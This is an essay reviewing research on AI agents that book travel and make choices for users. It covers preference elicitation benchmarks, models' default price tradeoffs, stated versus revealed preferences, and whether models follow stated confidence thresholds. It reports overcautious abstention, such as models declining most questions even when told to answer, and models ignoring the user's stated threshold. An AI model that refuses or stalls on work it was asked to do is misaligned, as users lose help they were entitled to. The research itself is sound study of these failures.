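*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had models plan trips for a user played by GPT-4o. The user starts with a vague request and reveals preferences only through hints. Someone who wants a direct flight, for example, might mention a packed schedule. In the main test, where a model could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, none of the 11 models drew out more than about 26% of the preferences by asking. The user also revealed some preferences unprompted when the conversation stalled.

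Uncovering preferences was only part of the difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher on its final choices. GPT-4o scored 0.71 when it could submit several options and get credit for the best, but 0.33 when it had to commit to one, as an agent spending someone's money must.

Those were mid-2025 models, but newer ones have similar trouble. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate an Android phone. The agent sees a log of the user's past actions on the phone, but not the user's profile, and it may ask questions. When the instructions were explicit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 94% of the easy tasks and 71% of the hard ones. It completed 44% of tasks like "order lunch for me", which depend on the user's preferences.

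The researchers reviewed the model's failures on the preference tasks by hand. In two-thirds of them, it hadn't asked enough questions, and it averaged only 0.4 questions per task overall. In another 27% of the failures, it satisfied some of the user's preferences but missed others. It misidentified a preference in only 2%. Asking more questions isn't enough by itself, since another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, asked about twice as often and still did worse.

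*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) used longer histories, with 56 simulated users and more than 2,000 preferences, some of which change over time. The tasks cover deliveries, local services and travel bookings. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded about half the time when given the full history, and succeeded in all four attempts on only a third of the tasks.

The researchers then gave the models the correct preferences for each task, so the models didn't have to infer them. Scores rose, but the DeepSeek and Claude models still averaged only 53% and 51%, and most other families stayed below 50%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in applying preferences, so writing them down may not be enough. However, these preferences were in ordinary language, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition, and a numerical rule may be easier to apply.

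### Turning a conversation into rules

A model that rereads the whole history before every decision has to infer the user's preferences again each time, and the user can't see what it inferred. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) proposes CLIPR, a system that writes down the preferences it infers.

CLIPR starts with sample requests and possible responses, but not the user's preferences among them. A language model identifies differences between the options that the conversation hasn't yet settled, such as hot or cold drinks, and generates questions about them. It then writes a short numbered list of rules and uses it to make decisions. If its accuracy drops unusually far below its past average, it can generate another question and propose a revision to the rules. It adopts the revision only if the new rules do at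 least as well as the old ones on the decisions it has already made.

The most informative comparison is with GATE, a method that uses similar questions but keeps the raw transcript instead of writing rules. With simulated users, CLIPR chose correctly 83% of the time on a set of kitchen tasks, against 64% for GATE. It also scored higher on two sets of household tasks, 48% against 34% and 67% against 60%. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR scored 84% against GATE's 70% on familiar kinds of task, but on unfamiliar ones the scores were 87% and 85%, too close to show a difference. All but one of the participants agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately. Rules written by one language model often worked when another model used them.

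CLIPR is therefore a compromise between the two approaches, since the agent infers the rules and the principal can read them. But most of the rules don't specify numerical tradeoffs. A typical rule is to prefer healthier snacks when they are available, with no limit on how much worse they may taste or how much more they may cost. In one published example, a user asks to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the system turns this into the less precise rule "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch; morning is fine."

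To book flights this way, the agent would have to ask about amounts. CLIPR also assumes that preferences stay stable and that the user gives feedback on every decision. That much feedback may be too much to expect from someone who delegated to save effort.

### What models choose when they know nothing about the user

When agents in VitaBench 2.0 missed a user's preferences, they often picked popular or highly rated items instead. Favouring high ratings is itself a default tradeoff, and researchers can measure it with the logit model. They offer a language model many pairs of options, record its choices and fit the coefficients, as for the traveller.

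*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models from eight developers. Each model chose between real New York hotels that differed in price, star rating, review score, location and other features, with no information about the guest. Every choice appeared twice, the second time with the order reversed, so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't be mistaken for a preference.

Five small models did little else. They picked the first hotel in 88% to 100% of cases, so whoever controls the order of the list controls their bookings. For 20 of the remaining models, Kireyev could calculate what the model would pay for one extra point on the ten-point review scale. Price enters his formula as a logarithm, which makes a dollar matter less on an expensive room, so he calculates the value at a nightly rate of $250:

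value of a review point = (review coefficient ÷ size of the log-price coefficient) × $250

On one subset of the tasks, the model Gemma2 9B had coefficients of 1.56 for reviews and 5.56 for price, which gives a dollar value for reviews of $70 (1.56/5.56 × $250). Across the full set of tasks, this value ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, a 16-fold difference. On identical two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

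The dollar value of a review point implied by each model's choices also differed among models from the same developer: $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. A company that switches to a smaller model to save on computing could therefore spend more on hotels, even with the same instructions.

More capable models chose more consistently, but capability didn't predict how they traded price against quality. All 20 models valued a review point more than people seem to. Estimates of that value from studies of human guests range from nothing to about $61 by Kireyev's conversions. However, those studies measured somewhat different things, and nobody has tested people on his tasks.

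*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by using the room features from a study of hotel guests in Hong Kong (Masiero and colleagues, 2015). The table gives some of the results in Hong Kong dollars per night, for rooms that cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
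|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

By human standards, all three models paid too little for the view and far too much for the club and the right to cancel. Part of the club's appeal came from the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails in its description. When the researchers cut those details, the value Llama put on the club fell to HK$864. A hotel could exploit this by writing more about whatever it wants to sell.

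*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov et al., 2025) asked six older models to accept or decline money on a user's behalf in return for some inconvenience. It defined a model's price as the payment the model accepts half the time. For an hour in a waiting room, the price ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent that valued travel time at either rate would book the traveller on the 11-hour flight. Most of the models also sometimes turned down money that came with no inconvenience, apparently because the offer looked suspicious.

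### How easily the defaults move

A default would matter less if a little information about the user reliably corrected it. Models respond to such information, but they often overreact. Reusens and colleagues told the models about three past choices in which the user had taken the more expensive room. The value the models placed on club access then rose to 6 to 10 times its earlier level, or roughly HK$8,500 to HK$12,000, which in effect meant that price had almost stopped affecting their choices. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so three choices between them can't show that anything is worth HK$8,500 to the user.

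Descriptions of the user had similar effects. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the cheaper room every time, so the logit model has no finite coefficients. When the user was on a business trip with all expenses paid, the same model's implied value for club access was HK$92,562 a night. That figure is implausibly high because the price coefficient, the denominator in the calculation, was close to zero. A real student might still pay a few dollars more for free cancellation, and a real employer would object to some prices.

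Wording can also change the tradeoff when it adds no facts about the user. When Cedro and colleagues had the user ask in the first person, GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. In Kireyev's tests, telling models to book for a "value-conscious" client made all six models he tested put a higher price on quality. For Gemma2 9B, the value of a review point rose from $70 to $215. A traveller who used that phrase to mean "don't waste my money" would have got an agent willing to spend more for quality.

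Letting models reason before answering lowered the figure, from $1,020 to $147 for Phi-4 Mini. The ranking of the models changed much less than the dollar amounts, so comparisons of which model is thriftier are more reliable than any particular price.

None of these studies covers the leading models released in the autumn of 2026. The newest models Kireyev names are the GPT-5.4 family and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the newest in the Hong Kong comparison is Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the link between capability and consistency holds, newer models will probably choose more consistently, but nothing in the results suggests their tradeoffs will be closer to any particular user's. Kireyev has released his tasks and code, so a company can measure a new model's defaults before letting it book anything.

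## Do people convey their preferences better in words or in choices?

If a model's default tradeoffs don't suit the traveller, she can describe what she wants or let the agent learn from her past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two in *Should I State or Should I Show?* and found that choices worked slightly better, mainly because people describe their own preferences poorly.

### Thirteen choices against one prompt

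Participants made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, such as a certain sum and a chance of a larger one. Each then wrote a prompt, in any form they liked, telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on it. They had a reason to write carefully, because an agent's decision could determine their bonus. Afterwards they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. For each person, Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the first 13 choices and another copy the prompt, and counted how many of the later choices each copy predicted. The analysis covers 267 people.

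| What the prediction was based on | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The prompt the person wrote | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |
| An economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The gap between choices and prompts is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only about one decision in 30. It looks bigger when compared with how much each improved on the 65% of decisions Claude got right for a complete stranger. Prompts added six percentage points and choices added nine.

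The economic model in the last row is a version of the logit model that includes a number for how strongly the person dislikes risk. Its score is statistically indistinguishable from Claude's, so Claude seems to have learned about as much from the choices as a standard method would.

Thirteen choices is a lot to ask of someone who wants to delegate. Two choices did as well as the prompt when they came from the harder lottery pairs or from pairs designed to expose inconsistencies. Two choices from the easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average, brought the match rate to just 68%. Similarly, an agent would learn nothing about what an hour is worth to a traveller if she picked a flight that was both cheaper and faster, but her choice between B and D would show which side of the $37 tipping point she is on.

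The test favored choices in one respect, because the later lotteries were close variants of the earlier ones. Two were earlier questions with the stakes multiplied by ten. A record of someone's weekend trips might be much less useful for predicting what they want from a conference trip, whereas a good written instruction could cover both.

### Why the prompts lost

A prompt can carry any information that choices can, and more, so the participants' prompts must have left something out. Ellis and Huang checked this by having Claude write a prompt for each person from the same 13 choices, under the same instructions. An agent that read only Claude's prompt reached 73%, significantly better than with the human-written prompts and about as good as with the choices. So the information could be put into words, but most participants hadn't done so.

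Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for participants' prompts, and were much more likely to mention expected value. Participants tended to write about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning. Some of the shortfall may come from limited effort rather than limited ability, since 239 characters is only two or three sentences. The gap was smaller among people who described themselves as patient, which fits that explanation, and among people comfortable with AI.

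Not every model writes better prompts than people do. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, choices kept their advantage, but GPT reached only 71% with its own prompts, no better than with the participants'. It reached 74% with Claude's prompts. So the quality of the description made the difference, and a company can't assume that a model will write a good one.

People also differ in how well they instruct an agent when there is no preference to describe. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had participants write instructions for agents that haggled over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Every participant had the same goal of getting as much of the $4,000 as possible, and could run simulated negotiations before submitting a prompt.

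Numerical summaries of the prompts' wording accounted for about 63% of the variation in outcomes, so the variation didn't come only from the randomness of language models. Participants' measured traits, such as demographics and personality, accounted for about 17%. Better models made little difference. *Agentic Interactions* calls skill at instructing agents "machine fluency", and reports that outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people who negotiated for themselves. Haggling prompts mostly describe strategy, though, so this experiment can't show how much is lost when people describe their tastes.

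Participants in the experiment saw examples of good and bad prompts. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk titled *Agentic Interactions*, lists numeric rules such as strict minimum and maximum prices among the bad ones. The experimenters seem to have offered this as advice without testing it.

### Who gained most from choices

Individual results varied a lot around the average. The agent given the choices did better for 46% of Ellis and Huang's participants, the agent given the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

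Choices helped most with people whose decisions broke the rules of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a 25% chance of $30 against a 20% chance of $40, and the theory implies that she should still prefer the $30. Many people switch to the $40. This is a form of the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. (The experiment used these probabilities; the prizes here are only for illustration.)

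Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. Among people with none, choices had no significant advantage over prompts. Each reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for prompts and 2.6 points for choices, so the advantage of choices was about six points larger among people with all four than among people with none. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with reversals have more to describe. Someone who follows the theory only has to convey how much she dislikes risk, while someone who doesn't also has to explain that she places special value on certainty and that she goes for the bigger prize when nothing is certain. Her choices reveal both of these preferences even if she hasn't noticed them.

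Participants were bad at telling which method suited them. Before the second round of lotteries, each picked one of the two agents to decide for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that turned out to be more accurate, which isn't significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. Those who trusted their prompt expected it to be a better guide than their choices, but on average their choices were the better guide. Asking users on a settings page "Would you rather write instructions or let us learn from your history?" would probably not match them well to the method that suits them.

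### Would numbers do better than prose?

None of these prompts had to contain a number. A prompt like "I like fast flights, but not at any price" leaves the agent to guess how much the user would pay to save an hour, while "$40 an hour" tells it. A direct test would collect people's own numerical tradeoffs, infer a second set from their choices, and have an AI agent act on each. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the case for or against written exchange rates has to rest on related studies.

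The closest study is *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026). Fifty people who handle email at work compared pairs of situations and chose the one where they would rather have an AI draft the message. The situations differed in urgency, the effort of writing, the importance of the other person and whether the message was routine. Afterwards, the participants ranked these four attributes by importance.

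| Weights | Urgency | Effort | Person | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From people's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| From people's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Urgency came first in the rankings but had almost no effect on the choices. Lai and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't rely on what users say about themselves, but the accuracy figures only weakly support this. No participant wrote down a weight; the researchers turned the rankings into one set of percentages for everybody. Urgency and effort nearly tied, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, yet urgency got a third more weight. The weights inferred from choices also appear to come from the same comparisons the researchers used to score them, which would inflate their accuracy.

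*Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting* (Whichello, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of measuring how much 459 Dutch diabetes patients valued seven attributes of glucose monitors. The patients gave 100 points to the improvement they cared about most and scored the others in proportion, up to 100 each. They also made a series of choices between devices, from which the researchers inferred weights. Both methods put cost and precision at the top. But the most important attribute had 14.9 times the weight of the least important in the results from choices, and only 1.4 times in the results from points.

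A difference that large would change what an agent buys. Suppose price matters most to a traveller and varies by $200, while a free checked bag matters least. The agent would pay up to $143 for the bag with a ratio of 1.4, but only up to $13 with a ratio of 14.9. The $13 sounds more plausible, although Whichello and colleagues compared the two sets of weights only with each other, not with any devices the patients later bought. People may spread points evenly because giving an attribute 7 out of 100 feels like dismissing it.

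However, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people can know very well how much weight they give to different attributes. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each one. In two versions of the study, the average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86. With films instead of homes, it was 0.57. The researchers described the homes study to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44.

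About half the people in the homes studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed at 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded. Other participants, who saw all the same choices and earned money for accuracy, made noticeably worse estimates, so people were not just inferring their weights from their own behaviour.

Unlike Ellis and Huang's participants, these people had a list of attributes with a scale for each, had just made 100 choices, and had been told to watch how they chose. That suggests the blank box is a large part of the problem, and that a form listing the right attributes would help people convey more of their preferences. The resulting exchange rates could still be inaccurate. Reported weights for homes were off by about 0.13 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the traveller's true weight on price were 0.2, an error of that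 size could make her dollars per hour wrong by more than half.

The form also has to list things the agent can measure. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated real responses. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that others perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on text-based measures of it. Similarly, a traveller may be right that comfort matters to her but still give the agent the wrong rule if she defines comfort as inches of legroom.

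### Letting the agent ask

An agent can also help people fill the blank box by asking them questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced GATE, the method that CLIPR outperformed in most of the tests described earlier, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. It asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would answer new cases. The study had 388 participants across all the methods.

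Interviews beat written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons of final accuracy. Yes-or-no questions beat written paragraphs in all three subjects, although the sample for the bread question was too small to be sure of this. Participants found the interviews no more tiring than writing, and often less so. The advantage of interviews was modest, and the results come from a model that is now old.

On email addresses, the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information at all. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. The rule was clear and checkable, but it didn't match what the person actually thought, presumably because they had pictured a few typical addresses and forgotten about universities. Showing them a made-up address ending in .edu would have exposed the mistake before the rule did any harm, just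 as seeing flight D might lead the traveller to drop her $600 cap.

Later work combines words with choices. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model first estimates how much a user would pay for each attribute, based on the task and sometimes a description of the user. These estimates are the starting values of a logit model, which is updated after each choice the user makes. Asking the language model to predict directly from past choices was never significantly better than this method, and was up to 18 points less accurate. Direct prediction compared more favorably in Ellis and Huang's study, where Claude did about as well as the fitted model.

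A model can also turn the choices into words. In *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), a language model matched 42.4% of customers' choices when it had only basic facts about each customer, and 51.6% when it also had its own summary of four past choices. As with CLIPR's rules, the customer can read the summary. People often accept a model's wording of their views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers preferred an AI version of their opinion, which they had been free to edit, to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they preferred it because it reflected their view better. But as the title indicates, the AI's wording can also mislead readers about what the writer thinks, including an agent that acts on a summary.

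### Whose mistakes should the agent copy?

Nearly all of these studies score a method by how well it predicts what people choose or how they judge new cases, so an agent that repeats the traveller's mistakes, such as buying nonrefundable tickets, scores well. Choices reflect haste, habit and bias as well as preferences, and she might disown much of what her choices show. *The Inversion Problem* (2024), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues, raises this objection and argues that algorithms should infer people's mental states, not merely predict their behaviour. Ellis and Huang cite it and accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear when choices and statements differ.

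The objection matters most for the finding about who gained from choice data. Those people had the most Allais reversals, and an agent that learns from their choices will reproduce the reversals. Whether it should depends on what they would say if shown the two choices side by side. A person who answers "certainty is worth something to me" has a preference that the agent ought to respect. If she says "that makes no sense, I'd change the second one", then the agent has learned her mistake, and part of its higher match rate comes from copying that mistake.

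People's statements can also misrepresent their preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarises a long-standing view in economics and marketing that statements tend to reflect ideals and socially acceptable answers, while choices reflect the constraints people actually face. In Lai and colleagues' email study, urgency came up in 20% of the explanations participants gave as they made each choice, but in 66% of those they gave looking back at the end. Lai and colleagues suspect this is partly because "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't feel like writing it". Similarly, a traveller who writes that she will pay $40 to save an hour may be describing how she thinks a busy person ought to travel.

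So it is hard to defend a general rule that one source outranks the other. A traveler's past bookings deserve less trust if she made them in a hurry or never saw the alternatives. Her statements deserve less if the honest answer is embarrassing or she has never had to make the tradeoff. But she can read a statement and object to it, which she can't do with a purchase history. An agent could infer "you pay about $25 to save an hour, and nothing to avoid a dawn departure" from her bookings and ask whether she wants it to keep booking that way. She might confirm the first half and strongly object to the second. Ellis and Huang's model-written prompts would have suited this kind of check, but their experiment scored the prompts only on prediction.

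## Do language models apply a stated threshold to a single decision?

The traveller's 90% instruction is useful only if the agent's behaviour depends on the number. If the agent would ask her just as often if she had written 60%, it isn't following her rule, even if it seems careful.

Researchers have tested this mainly with factual questions, because they can check whether an answer is right. The model can either answer or decline, which is called abstention. Abstention corresponds to asking the traveller, and the threshold is the minimum probability of being right that the model needs before it answers.

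### Putting the scoring rule in the prompt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proposed that tests of language models should state such a threshold in the question. Most tests give a model nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise its score. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. With a 75% threshold, the prompt states that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer nothing. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

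By the formula derived earlier, this is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points for each error and no points for abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version by the same researchers, mistakenly pairs 75% with a penalty of 2. If the principal states the percentage, the agent doesn't have to do the conversion.

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. In all cases but one, a higher threshold led to more abstention. Stating the rule also improved the scores. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points a question when the prompt omitted the penalty and 0.18 when it included the rule. Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

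Models seem to follow an instruction to always answer much more easily than one that sets an intermediate threshold. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions when the prompt contained no scoring rule. With an instruction to make its best guess because only correct answers counted, it declined 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16% to 22%.

Wang and colleagues found an even weaker response. In their test, RiskEval, the researchers tell models the penalty for an error, which ranges from 0.1 to 100 points and corresponds to thresholds from 9% to 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, the models' abstention rates and reported confidence barely changed across that range. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

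### What a model needs in order to comply

A model can fail to follow a stated threshold for several reasons, and a score alone doesn't show which. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separates three requirements, which also apply to a booking agent.

- Abstention must be an available reply. An agent with no way to reach the traveller, or one that treats every request as an order to buy something, can't follow her rule.
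- The model must apply the threshold to a probability of being right. Reading "90%" as a general plea for caution isn't enough.
- The model must have a usable estimate of that probability, and use it. If the agent's estimates are unrelated to what the traveller likes, comparing them correctly with 90% does her no good.

An agent can fail at any of these and still have an abstention rate that looks reasonable. An agent that asks about nine flights in ten will rarely buy an unwanted ticket, but it might ask that often whatever threshold she wrote.

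### The wording outweighed the number

Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training (12 versions in total). Every prompt included the rule from Kalai and colleagues, and half also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
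|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

Other wording changes also had more effect than the threshold. At a 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the same rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that permitted abstention but gave no threshold led to a rate of 55%.

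An abstention rate of 93% leaves little room to rise, but Moon points out that abstention also did not rise without the line, where there was plenty of room. With the line, four other models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

The individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that follows the rule and has fixed beliefs can't decline a question at a 50% threshold and then answer it at 90%. Without the extra line, the models made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in the worst case. Some of this may be noise, or the stated threshold may have changed the model's confidence. With the line, reversals nearly vanished, but mostly because the models declined almost every question. The final version of OLMo 3, for instance, declined 483 of 500 questions at a 50% threshold. When forced to answer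 those 483, it got 32% right.

So for the traveller, adding "you may message me before booking" could change the agent's behaviour far more than raising the threshold from 80% to 90%. She should include such a line, since otherwise the agent may not treat asking as an option. But if the agent then asks more often, she can't conclude that it is applying the 90% threshold.

### When the model doesn't have to estimate anything

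Moon also ran a test in which the prompt gave the probability that a model's earlier answer was correct. The prompt included that answer and the scoring rule, and the model had to choose whether to submit the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should submit under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one.

The test measures threshold responsiveness, or how much decisions change when only the stated threshold changes. For stated chances between 60% and 85%, where the two thresholds require different actions, Moon calculated how much less often the model submitted its answer under the 90% threshold than under the lower one. He then subtracted the same difference for chances of 20%, 40% and 95%, where the right action is the same under both. The score is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold.

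The average score was 0.037. A model that shifts gradually instead of switching at the threshold would also score well below 1, but Moon's example of such a model scores 0.22, about six times the average. Part of the shortfall arose because two of the four model families gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the stated chance. But OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated chance and still barely responded to the threshold.

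When Moon removed the question and the answer, leaving only the numbers, average responsiveness rose to 0.18, and one family reached 0.30 to 0.51. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar contrast in larger models. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused only 6% to 42% of a set of hard science questions. When Wu and colleagues applied the same scoring to a plain gamble, such as picking one of four boxes, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

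These models can do the arithmetic when weighing payoffs is the whole task, but they often fail to do it while also working out an answer. In a sample response from the same experiments, a model was 95% confident and stood to gain 1 point or lose 8. It reasoned that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain, although answering was worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8, or 0.55 points on average. Such a model reacts to the size of the loss without multiplying it by its probability. A booking agent that did this would keep asking the traveller about flights it was almost certain she wanted.

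### Larger models that did respond

The best evidence that models can use a threshold comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt told the model to pick an answer, silently estimate the chance that the answer was right, and give it only if the estimate was above a threshold. Otherwise, the model was to reply "5" to seek advice from a better-informed model, which is close to what a booking agent does when it asks. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

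GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence in the answer had about as strong an effect as the threshold did. (The researchers measured confidence beforehand, from the probabilities the model gave to the four options, and adjusted it to match its accuracy on other questions.) They then fitted a logistic formula, like the one for the traveller's past choices, to find the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain:

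tipping point = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. For a model that followed the instruction exactly, the tipping point would equal its confidence. For GPT-4o at 80% confidence it was about 46%, so the model often abstained when the rule told it to answer. At full confidence the formula gives 82%. An agent that behaved this way under the traveller's 90% rule would ask her slightly more often than not even about flights it was certain she wanted.

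GPT-4o was also overcautious when the threshold was low. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

GPT-4o and Qwen gave their own confidence too much weight relative to the threshold, Gemma gave it too little, and DeepSeek weighted the two almost equally. A threshold that a principal has adjusted for one model may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

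Gemma also needed a different prompt. With the original wording, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can therefore respond to a threshold when the wording is chosen for that purpose, but it might not respond as well to an instruction that a traveller writes herself.

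Another part of the same study supports the idea that models have a usable sense of confidence. The researchers found a pattern in Gemma's internal activity that differed between confident and unconfident answers, then strengthened or weakened it. Gemma abstained 7% of the time with the strongest boost and 67% with the strongest reduction. Confidence therefore helps cause the decision to abstain, at least in Gemma, though this doesn't show that the confidence is accurate.

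It is unclear why these models responded when those in RiskEval did not. Kumaran and colleagues stated a percentage, gave abstention its own numbered reply and told the model to estimate first, whereas RiskEval stated a penalty that the model had to convert. But a small check by Kalai and colleagues suggested that stating a penalty or a reward for abstaining made little difference. Size probably also matters. On a related set of factual questions, none of Moon's four finished small models abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%, while the frontier models in the Kalai experiment mostly did. But size may not fully explain the RiskEval result, because RiskEval included fairly capable models such as Gemini 3 Flash.

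Moon's results cover open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the four large models that Kalai and colleagues tested date from 2025. Leading models released since then may follow thresholds better. A developer can easily check by giving an agent the same decisions twice, once with a threshold of 50% and once with 90%, and counting how many change and in which direction.

### Splitting the decision into steps

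The models in Wu and colleagues' study could do the arithmetic when it was the only task, so the researchers tried separating it from the other steps. One prompt asked for an answer, another asked for the model's confidence in that answer, and a third gave the model the payoffs and asked it to use expected value to decide whether to answer or refuse. The table gives average points per question on the hard science set when a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 8 and a refusal scored zero. With these payoffs, the right confidence threshold for answering is 89%.

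| Prompt | Average of six models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| States the payoffs | −3.47 | −3.21 |
| Lists the three steps in a single prompt | −3.43 | −3.29 |
| Uses a separate prompt for each step | −1.31 | −0.05 |

Separate prompts prevented most of the losses, while listing the steps in one prompt prevented almost none. Refusing every question would still have scored higher than the best result in the table. Separate prompts also slightly lowered the average score when the penalty for errors was small, because some models then refused questions on which even a random guess would have had a positive expected score.

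These 2024 models wrote out their reasoning in a single response. Later models that reason at length may separate the steps without being told to. A booking agent can use the same design with only one extra call to the model. The first call chooses flight B, a fresh call estimates how likely the traveller is to approve of B, and the agent then compares that estimate with 90%.

### Comparing the numbers outside the model

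Ordinary code can compare a model's confidence with the threshold without error. Wang and colleagues did this with the confidence that models reported in RiskEval, answering only when it was above the correct threshold. Scores rose for all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. For penalties of 10 and above, the average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to −0.004 for GPT-5-nano and from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash.

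All ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering. The code applied the threshold perfectly, but the estimates it used were poor. Gemini 3 Flash reported 89% confidence on average, and its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

The usual remedy is recalibration. A developer collects cases with known outcomes, measures how often the model is right at each reported confidence, and replaces the reported number with that frequency. Moon did this with P(True), the probability a model gives to "yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct. After recalibration on questions like those in the test, models using the external threshold answered 46% of questions at 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, so their behaviour finally changed with the stated threshold. This method clearly outscored the prompt with the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%,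 but there was no clear difference at 75%.

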